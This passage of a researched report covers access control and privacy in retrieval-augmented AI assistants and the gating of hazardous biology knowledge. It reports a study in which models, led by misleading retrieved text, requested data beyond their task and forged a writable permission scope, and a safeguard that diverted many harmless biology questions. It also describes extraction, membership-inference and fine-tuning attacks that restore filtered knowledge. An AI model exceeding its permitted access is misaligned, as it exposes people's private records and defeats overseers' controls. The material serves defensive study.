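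The 30-day limit is the company's own target. The GDPR generally requires a response within a month, but Sun and colleagues conclude from past decisions that the deletion itself may take longer. Google Cloud, for example, promises to delete all copies within 180 days. The GDPR still requires erasure "without undue delay", so the company should be able to justify each wait. When it replies to Berg, it should state what it has already erased, what remains in backups, and the date the last backup will expire.

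## Controlling who can read the datastore and what leaks through answers

The hospital's company usually wants to control who can read Anna Berg's note, not erase it. Her doctor needs the note, a billing clerk needs only her invoices, and a visiting student should see neither. The company therefore has to attach permissions to every record and apply them before any text reaches the model. Even then, people who are allowed to use the assistant can sometimes learn more from its answers than the company intended.

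Hospitals usually grant permissions through roles. In role-based access control, as *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes it, an administrator assigns each user one or more roles and gives each role access to a set of records. A user may read any record that is assigned to at least one of their roles. When a nurse changes wards, the administrator changes one role assignment instead of the permissions on thousands of records.

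Search software doesn't follow these rules unless someone builds them in, because it ranks records by similarity. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested a datastore shared by several organizations. Without a permission check, searches returned another organization's data in 98% to 100% of their probes. They define secure retrieval as returning only

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

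where q is the question, u the user, d a record in the datastore D, θ a similarity threshold and P the permission policy. They attach the labels when a document enters the datastore, so that every passage cut from it inherits them.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the datastore holds 100,000 records and the student may read 1,000 of them, or 1%. The simplest design finds the ten records most similar to the student's question, then discards those the student may not read. If permitted records are no more likely than others to match the question, an average of 0.1 of the ten remain, and there is a 90% chance that the student gets no records, even if the datastore holds ten useful ones they may read.

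The software can compensate by fetching more candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, call the required multiple the inflation factor. It is the number of records in the index divided by the number the user may read, here 100. Fetching 1,000 candidates leaves ten permitted records on average, but at least ten only 54% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,600 candidates. The odds are better if the student asks about their own work and worse if they ask about a restricted subject.

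A safer design selects the permitted records first and searches only those. If there are 1,000 permitted records, the software can compare the question with each one. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra found that this kind of scan was faster than a graph index for groups smaller than about 3,000 records.

For users with wider permissions, some databases can apply the filter during the search. Arceo and Narsing report that this keeps recall perfect however large the datastore grows. That may not hold for every index, since *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) cites work showing that filters can break the assumptions behind approximate search. The company should measure recall separately for users with few permissions, because an average over all users could hide low recall for them.

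The company could also build a separate index for each role.

| Design | Security | Recall for a user allowed 1% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | The software fetches restricted records before checking them | Very low, unless it fetches over 100 times as many candidates | One copy of the data, but slow searches |
| Filter before or during the search | The software checks permissions before fetching text | High, if the index handles filters well | One copy of the data |
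| Separate index per role | A search can't reach records outside the role's index | High | Several copies of shared records |

Zhong and colleagues measured how much storage the last design needs, using a million Wikipedia entries and simulated permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single index, and one per combination of roles took up to 408 times as much. Their system, HoneyBee, puts roles with overlapping permissions in the same index. When the permissions followed an organizational hierarchy, HoneyBee was up to six times as fast as filtering after the search and used 1.4 times the storage. With randomly assigned permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage.

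Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra divide the records into finer blocks, one for each exact set of roles that may read them, then copy or merge the blocks within a storage limit. Their system was roughly 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee in their tests. But they found that a single filtered index is more efficient for users who may read most of the data, so a hospital might use a single index for doctors and smaller ones for students.

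### Details that undermine a filter

Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is to filter after the search. Arceo and Narsing consider it secure but bad for recall. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites a result by Namboothiri in which this design exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing probably count different events as exposure than Namboothiri does. Namboothiri argues that the permission check must come before any learned component, so a restricted passage may count as exposed even if the user never sees it. The difference matters because a ranking model, log or cache that handles the passage before the check can keep a copy.

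*Privacy Conductor* (2026) warns that if software ranks records by their sensitive content before checking permissions, the order of the results can also reveal information the user shouldn't have. The number of results can do the same. If a search for "Anna Berg penicillin" returns three results instead of the usual ten, the user may guess that the system hid seven. *Privacy Conductor* therefore checks permissions using only labels and fetches the text afterward.

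A filter also depends on accurate permission labels. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, kept text, embeddings and permissions in one database of 50,000 documents, so the labels couldn't get out of sync with the text. This eliminated leakage between organizations and cut search time within one organization by 74%. Asking a language model to judge permissions works less well. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for such a filter, and Liu, Wang and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter did better in the same test.

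Some records need finer labels. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates the permissions to ask about a person, use a source and see a particular field. A receptionist might be allowed to see when Berg's appointment is but not why she has one. If one passage contains both facts, the company has to split it or mask part of it.

### Why an instruction to the model isn't access control

Telling the model not to discuss patients with students may not stop it from doing so. The model receives that instruction as text in the same prompt as the student's question and the retrieved passages, and either can lead the model to disregard it. Arceo and Narsing therefore assume that the model may reveal anything in its prompt. Instead of giving it every relevant passage, they enforce permissions before the software assembles the prompt.

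The same problem arises when a model chooses what to search. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani et al., 2026) studies assistants that call a search tool and name the customer whose data they want. The server checks that the user may read that customer's data. This check is enough for an ordinary program, which requests only what its code specifies, but a language model's request depends on everything in its prompt.

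Suppose a manager is allowed to read the records of six wards but is working on only one. A misleading sentence in a retrieved document could prompt the model to request another ward's records. The server would approve the request because the manager has access to those records, which could then end up in a report for someone who doesn't.

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of them, the model had a plausible pretext for reading data outside its task. It tried to do so 26 times, and the server supplied the data every time. The researchers then removed the customer's name from the tool and had the server take the permitted scope from the user's verified login. The model could no longer request another customer's data through the tool. But in 12 of 56 trials, it got around the tool by forging the scope, which was writable in the test. A company using this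 method therefore has to protect the login data cryptographically.

### Permissions that survive in caches, memory and summaries

Suppose Berg's doctor moves to another hospital and the company revokes the doctor's access to Berg's note. The assistant may still have a record of Berg's allergy in a saved conversation, a cached answer or a ward summary. Arceo and Narsing point out that software often carries passages forward in a conversation without checking permissions again. Before each call to the model, the software should check that the user still has permission to read every passage, including those it showed the same user a minute ago.

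Caches need the same check. If the assistant caches an answer it gave the doctor and the student asks the same question, it could return Berg's allergy without searching the datastore. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends separate caches for different users, even though they are somewhat less efficient.

Summaries are harder because they combine records with different permissions. Liu's system labels each item in an assistant's memory with its audience, the people present when the assistant learned it. A summary that can't be split gets the intersection of its sources' audiences:

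$$A_{\text{summary}} = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

If the doctor and the pharmacist may read Berg's note, and the doctor and the billing clerk may read her invoice, only the doctor may read a summary of both. The assistant can use an item only if everyone in the current conversation may read it. If it can't tell who is present, it uses only public items. Someone can grant another person access to a particular item, but the grant doesn't cover summaries made from that item, so the person can't use it to read those summaries after the grant ends.

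Liu tested this on 10,000 simulated histories of conversations among several people. None of the system's 200,000 prompts contained a forbidden item, whereas 82% of the prompts built by a search without permission checks did. The restrictions didn't make permitted items harder to find. The system's recall matched that of other methods enforcing the same rules and was 30 percentage points higher than the unrestricted search's, where forbidden items took up places in the results.

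A revocation takes effect at the next model call, so it can't stop an answer already in progress. This matters more for assistants that work for hours. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that operators should decide explicitly whether to check permissions when a task starts, at each access or when it finishes. It also argues that they should be able to trace every result of an access they later find was improper. The links from summaries to source records that the company needs for deletion would also allow this tracing.

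### The Enron experiment

Permissions can't protect text from someone who is allowed to query the system but not to copy its contents. Huang, Gupta and colleagues were the first to study this risk, in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023). They used kNN-LMs, which mix the model's predictions with words from similar records. Their private data was about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They compared a public GPT-2 model with a copy fine-tuned on the emails, each with and without a datastore of the emails.

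The simulated attacker could only ask the system to continue a text or to score how predictable a text was. Huang and colleagues counted how many real phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses appeared in the attacker's 1,000 most promising outputs. They also checked 5,000 outputs for whole-text reconstructions, which they defined as outputs with a word-overlap score above 0.5 when compared with at least one private email.

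| System | Perplexity on emails | Identifiers recovered | Texts reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private datastore leaks more than private fine-tuning. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because the datastore leaked seven more identifiers but 29 fewer texts. Their results do show that keeping text out of the weights isn't enough to keep it confidential.

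To reduce the leaks, the researchers replaced the identifiers in both the datastore and the fine-tuning text with a marker, a dummy value or a random public value. The attacker then recovered no identifiers, and with the random public values perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38.

A kNN-LM can use one model to encode stored text and another to encode the user's query. The query model also makes the predictions that don't come from the datastore, so its training affects leakage more. Huang and colleagues cleaned the datastore and the training text of one model at a time. The attacker recovered zero or one identifier when that was the query model, and 16 to 23 when it was the model that encodes stored text.

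Whole texts were much harder to protect, because no list of patterns can cover everything private in an email. Replacing the private datastore with public text only reduced reconstructions from 656 to 561, because the fine-tuned model had itself memorized many emails. Using the public model for queries cut reconstructions to 54, but perplexity rose to 31.57, slightly worse than the public model's score with no datastore. The best compromise was a model fine-tuned on a mixture of private and public text, which left about 500 reconstructions.

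### Extraction from RAG systems

RAG puts whole passages in the prompt, so a model can copy from them at length. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested defenses against such copying on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. Without protection, their models copied 20-token stretches from documents they weren't supposed to quote in 64% to 89% of ordinary tests. Adding a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document reduced copying to zero.

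An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model with eight billion weights (confidence interval 37% to 61%). The filter detected the documents' wording, but the model could state the same facts in other words. Such a filter might satisfy the publisher of the news article, whose copyright covers wording, but it wouldn't protect Berg, whose allergy can be revealed in one word.

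Stronger defenses can make the assistant much less useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe one that discards passages that don't match the question closely enough. It reduced copying but also cut an answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13. Another defense screened out requests that looked like extraction attempts. It stopped the attempts in English, but 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% of those in Swahili still succeeded.

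Published success rates probably overstate how well such defenses work. Of the 118 papers in the survey, 108 report an improvement, but only 11 let the attacker adapt over several questions. Only 16 consider an attacker who is an authorized user, although someone like a paying subscriber or a hospital employee is best placed to copy a datastore. The most popular test data also comes from general question sets, which contain few secrets.

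### Membership inference and differential privacy

An attacker may only need to know whether a record exists. In membership inference, the attacker uses the system's answers to judge whether a particular text is in its datastore. If an addiction clinic's datastore holds a note about someone, learning that the note exists reveals that the person is a patient there, whatever the note contains.

Differential privacy is a formal defense against this. It adds randomness so that no single record can change the system's behavior by more than a set amount. Let M be the system, D the datastore and D′ the same datastore without one record. For every set S of possible answers, the basic version requires

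$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

and the same with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If the system would answer "penicillin" 2% of the time without Berg's note, then with ε = 1 it can do so at most 5.4% of the time with the note. At ε = 10 the permitted ratio is about 22,000, so the formula no longer rules out a correct answer every time.

A strict guarantee would therefore defeat the purpose of the hospital's assistant, because a doctor who asks about Berg's allergy needs an answer that depends on one record. Differential privacy is better suited to questions whose answers draw on many records, such as which side effects patients commonly report.

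The protection also weakens with use, because the ε values of separate answers add up. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a system called Private-RAG that answers hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10, where simple addition would give about 1,000. It gives each document its own privacy budget and permanently stops retrieving the document once that budget runs out. In a hospital, a patient's note could become unavailable after too many questions about it.

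The survey also covers a method by Abouelenein and Torki that adds the randomness while building the datastore. The method reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 70.2% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing when half the tested texts are members. The system's task accuracy fell by 2.6%. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that such protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

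### Rewriting passages to remove private facts

The company could instead edit the passages so that the model never reads the private facts. Editing one passage at a time isn't enough, because harmless passages can identify a person when combined. One record might list the patient in room 12 as allergic to penicillin, and a visitor log might show that Anna Berg is in room 12. A model that retrieves both can infer her allergy, though neither links her to it alone. Role-based permissions don't prevent this either, because they control access to each record separately, and a user may have the roles needed to read both.

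Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Erase Private Knowledge from Multi-Documents for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a system called Eraser4RAG for this problem. It works in four steps:

1. Software extracts facts from all the retrieved passages as triples, such as "James Cook, took part in, Seven Years' War".
2. It joins the triples into one graph, which shows how facts in different passages connect.
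3. The data's owner marks which triples are private.
4. A small language model rewrites each passage, using the private and public triples from the whole set.

In the researchers' example, Cook's part in the Seven Years' War is private. Eraser4RAG shortens "saw action in the Seven Years' War" to "saw action" in one passage and replaces the war's name with "a significant conflict" in another. A method that edited each passage separately left the war's name in the second passage.

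Wang, Chen and colleagues first trained the rewriting model on examples from GPT-4o, then refined it with a reward:

$$R = r_{\text{pub}} \cdot e^{-p\, r_{\text{pri}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{pub}}$ and $r_{\text{pri}}$ are the shares of public and private triples that remain, and $p$ sets the penalty for leaks. With $p$ at 20, leaving 5% of the private triples cuts the reward by 63%. Training raised $p$ gradually to 40.

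The table compares the result with GPT-4o editing one passage at a time and with DP-KSA, a differentially private method that gives the model a few keywords instead of passages. The ranges cover four sets of questions.

| Measure | Eraser4RAG | GPT-4o | DP-KSA (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts remaining | 11–15% | 16–19% | 4–6% |
| Public facts remaining | 44–48% | 43–48% | 4–6% |
| Private pairs still linked across passages | 21–33% | 37–38% | 5–7% |
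| Private questions still answered | 37% | 43% | 29% |
| Accuracy on harmless Natural Questions (38.7% unedited) | 35.7% | 34.6% | 19.5% |

Eraser4RAG kept most of the system's accuracy, but it left too many private facts in place for a hospital to rely on it alone. It also lost more than half the public facts, although the researchers chose difficult passages in which private and public facts shared a name or other detail. The figure for linked pairs may overstate the risk, because it counts any chain of facts between two names, even if a reader couldn't infer the private fact from it.

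The 37% is also hard to interpret because the questions came from public datasets, and Llama 3, which wrote the answers, may have known some of them from its training. Testing it without retrieval would show whether it did.

The company also has to decide when to rewrite sensitive text. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) argues for protecting text before indexing it, because later filtering can't remove all the risk once the original is in the prompt. But if the company stored only a rewritten note, Berg's doctor wouldn't see her allergy either. The company could store the full note for the staff who treat her and a rewritten version for students, with separate permissions.

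## Gating hazardous knowledge for vetted users

The hospital's company keeps its virus protocol in the datastore so that only vetted staff can use it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI developers do something similar with dual-use text, which could help either a vaccine researcher or someone trying to build a weapon. A developer would filter this text out of its training data and keep it in a datastore open only to users it trusts.

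Permission filters like the ones a hospital uses for patient records could control who can access the datastore. For the proposal to work, the model's weights must also not contain the same knowledge, and the model must still be able to use the stored text when a vetted user asks.

### Training without the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. To build their filters, they first had another model extract telltale terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, which was about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and cleared almost half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

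O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge of biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, ordinary biology and common sense.

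The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards that the researchers had added to other models after training. A company could therefore remove such safeguards by accident while fine-tuning its model for an innocent purpose, such as improving its tone.

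The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on, and note that creating the WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000. A restricted datastore would already contain such text, so a leak could help someone retrain a filtered model as well as add the text to its prompts.

Filtering doesn't always have such a clear effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized Anthropic model. The model's accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The unfiltered model scored little better than chance,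 which limited how far its accuracy could fall.

### Reading the text restores the ability

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information given to them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

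A gated store is useful only if the model can understand passages it never trained on. The filtered model still knows enough language and biology to do this, so a vetted virologist can use the same model as everyone else, with access to more records. But the model reads text from the store the same way it reads text pasted into the prompt. The gate controls only who gets the text from the developer, so anyone who obtains it elsewhere can restore the model's ability to answer by pasting it in.

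Circuit breaking, a defense the researchers applied after training, reduced this problem by disrupting a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous subjects. Models with this defense resisted answering even when given the abstract. The defense would also obstruct a vetted virologist, but it consists of small add-on weights, so a developer that runs its own model could in principle attach them for the public and leave them off for vetted users. No defense in the experiments withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

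### Hosted and downloadable models

How much the gate achieves depends on who runs the model and where else the text is available.

| | The text is on the open web | The text is only in the restricted store |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Anyone can paste the text into a prompt, but the developer can screen requests and answers | The gate works as intended unless the text leaks |
| Downloadable model | Anyone can supply the text or fine-tune on it, and the developer can't see them do it | The model stays ignorant unless the text leaks, but vetted users need a separate service to search the store |

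The proposal works best for a hosted model and unpublished text, such as the hospital's virus protocol. If the protocol were on a public website, the developer would also have to screen the assistant's web search results, or the assistant could fetch the protocol for an unvetted user.

Filtering a downloadable model's training data protects against people who don't have the hazardous text and won't take the time to collect it. The developer can't recall the model if the filter missed something. The developer also can't revoke passages that a vetted user has already copied, so it should keep the datastore on its own servers and return answers instead of documents where it can.

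### Does someone who can find the text need a model?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can search for hazardous text can read it themselves, so the model probably adds little. If they are right, this weakness is less serious. Their experiment fits this argument, because a non-expert with the abstract could have answered the questions without help. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a model helps with harder tasks. A person may find a paper but be unable to follow it or adapt its method to their equipment.

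The argument looks weaker for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's assessments, Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Such a user can already search the web, so the model must be adding something besides access to text. O'Brien and colleagues' models were much weaker and weren't competitive even with other open models of their size.

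A direct test of the gated store would compare people with and without the model. Anthropic has run controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Researchers could add a third group with the internet and a filtered model. If this group did no better than the internet-only group, the argument for gating would hold for that task. If it did as well as the group with the full model, filtering would do little to stop people who can search the internet.

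### Deciding how hazardous a text is

A developer that sorts its training text by hazard needs a scale. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data |
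| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural forms |

BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and controls would become stricter at each level above it. The proposal covers newly created data, before it becomes generally available to AI developers, so it avoids having to restrict text that anyone can already download. A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), calls on governments, research funders and other organizations to impose such restrictions on a narrow set of data and to reassess them regularly.

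Some evidence suggests that leaving data out of training can keep a model from gaining a capability. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the viruses covered by BDL-1 from its training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the Bloomfield et al. researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting others it hadn't trained on. As with the biology abstracts, someone who has the missing data can restore much of the missing capability.

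The levels may not match what a model can learn from the data. They are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements to predict traits such as how easily a virus spreads, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If that approach works widely, data at the lower levels could be more hazardous than its level indicates.

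They also designed the levels for data such as sequences and measurements, not for text that a language model reads. Their examples don't include written laboratory protocols, which on a literal reading would fall into BDL-0. For this kind of text, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) suggests having experts break a hazardous activity into components and rate each one by how often knowledge of it serves harmless and harmful purposes. Growing a dangerous virus, for example, involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and operating specialized equipment. The company could then open the equipment instructions to most laboratory staff and restrict the rest. This fails if a step is essential to both harmless and harmful work.

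Even with good categories, a filter will misplace some documents. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognizing harmful documents in a synthetic set. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

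A datastore makes some of these mistakes easier to correct. If a filter wrongly removes a harmless biology paper, the developer can put it in an open part of the datastore, where the model can retrieve it for any user. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues flagged with a word list but then cleared with a classifier would be natural candidates.

### Deciding who may read it

Wybitul would require no check for basic knowledge, proof of identity for moderately risky knowledge, and something like a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. The system would refuse restricted requests by default, even if they looked harmless. This would make it harder to get a dangerous answer by splitting the question into innocent-looking parts, because each part would require credentials.

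Wybitul's system has to detect which category an answer belongs to. Wybitul considers training a separate model for each level of access, so that each model lacks the knowledge its users aren't authorized to access, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of models. A gated datastore could achieve something similar with one filtered model and several sets of records.

Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. By comparison, an existing safety classifier wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. Most users would never notice the checks, but a virologist might face them all day.

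*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the security organization Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives more detailed advice. It rates tools on four levels of risk and sets different requirements for downloading a tool and for using it through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it as a hosted service |
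|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

To verify that a user is legitimate, the developer checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To verify that the user has a reason for access, it might hold a video call or inspect government identification, then look for publications or other links to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, it checks funding documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

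The framework covers AI tools, but its distinction between downloading a model and using a hosted service is also useful for a datastore. Letting a user copy whole passages of the virus protocol is like letting them download a model, because the company loses control of what they do next. Letting them only ask questions is closer to offering a hosted service. The company could therefore require a documented project before showing the protocol itself, but only a good reason before answering questions about it. It would still have to watch for users who reconstruct the protocol one question at a time.

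### Researchers whom the gate shuts out

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favor established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An independent researcher may have a good reason to read a document but no institutional email address. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one expert they interviewed wanted people rather than automated checks to judge applications. A hosted service can also widen access because its users don't need the computers or expertise to run a model themselves. Wybitul suggests temporary manual approval for researchers in countries that don't offer the required certificates.

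Access controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the Biosecurity Data Levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But officials first have to recognize the outbreak, and the researchers who could help them do so may be waiting for approval. Lifting restrictions is also hard to reverse, because the data remains in circulation after the outbreak ends.

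### Watching users after they pass

A vetted scientist can still misuse the store. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company didn't know whether the scientists intended to make a weapon, but they had reportedly evaded geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Their behavior raised suspicion even though their expertise would have helped them pass a credential check.

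Bloomfield and colleagues list several ways to monitor people who have access. A data provider can log every request, flag unusual behavior such as a surge in downloads shortly before someone leaves their job, and plant decoy records that no legitimate project would need. It can also limit how much each person retrieves. Suppose a store holds 10,000 passages, each question returns five, and a user may ask 20 questions a day. One user would need at least 100 days to copy the whole store, which gives the operator time to notice the copying.

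For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where scientists run their software on the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. If scientists train a model on highly hazardous data there, its weights have to stay inside too. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest storing embeddings instead of the original data where possible, but embeddings may not be safe to release, since researchers have reconstructed text from them.

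### What developers do in 2026

The two parts of the proposal, filtering out hazardous text and vetting users, exist separately. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data, though none gave precise details. Anthropic and OpenAI vet users who want more help with biology, but their programs control access to models and safeguards. Neither company describes a restricted datastore of the text it filtered out.

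Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects a restricted request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which has less biological ability. An update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85%, which shows how many requests the first version had diverted unnecessarily. The system still diverts dual-use questions about virology and toxicology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use several of the company's models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar program with three levels of access for security professionals.

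OpenAI limits access to GPT-Rosalind, its model family for biologists. An organization must show that its research is legitimate and beneficial, that it has controls against misuse, and that it restricts access to approved staff, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access levels, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for the most advanced. Approval for Discovery doesn't include Research, and Discovery users face stricter monitoring. In May 2026, OpenAI extended access to vetted biodefense developers and US government partners, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

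Organizations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology can apply separately. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks about the organization and its planned uses. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers with beneficial aims.

OpenAI restricts the model rather than the data, which is the reverse of a gated datastore. It offers everyone a plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, but restricts GPT-Rosalind, the model that is best at using them. The sources are mostly public, so restricting them would accomplish little.

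### Skills that aren't stored as text

The developers' choice makes sense if much of the danger lies in what a model can do rather than in particular documents. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can rebuild hazardous knowledge by combining harmless facts it retains. If a developer removed every protocol for growing a virus, a capable model might still work out the steps from general microbiology. Removing the microbiology too would make the model much less useful to doctors and students.

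Practical skill is hard to remove for the same reason. Wybitul cites a finding that leading models have more tacit knowledge of virology, the practical know-how that protocols often omit, than 94% of expert virologists. Models presumably learn this from many ordinary documents, few of which a hazard filter would flag. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of the training text, and less well for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests.

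The same limit affects vetted users. A datastore supplies facts more reliably than skills, so a filtered model might quote the correct temperature from the virus protocol but be unable to explain why an experiment failed. A vetted virologist might then prefer a restricted model trained on the literature. Before choosing the datastore, the company should have its virologists try both options on the same laboratory problems. It should also test the filtered model without the datastore to see how much of the protocol it can work out from ordinary biology.
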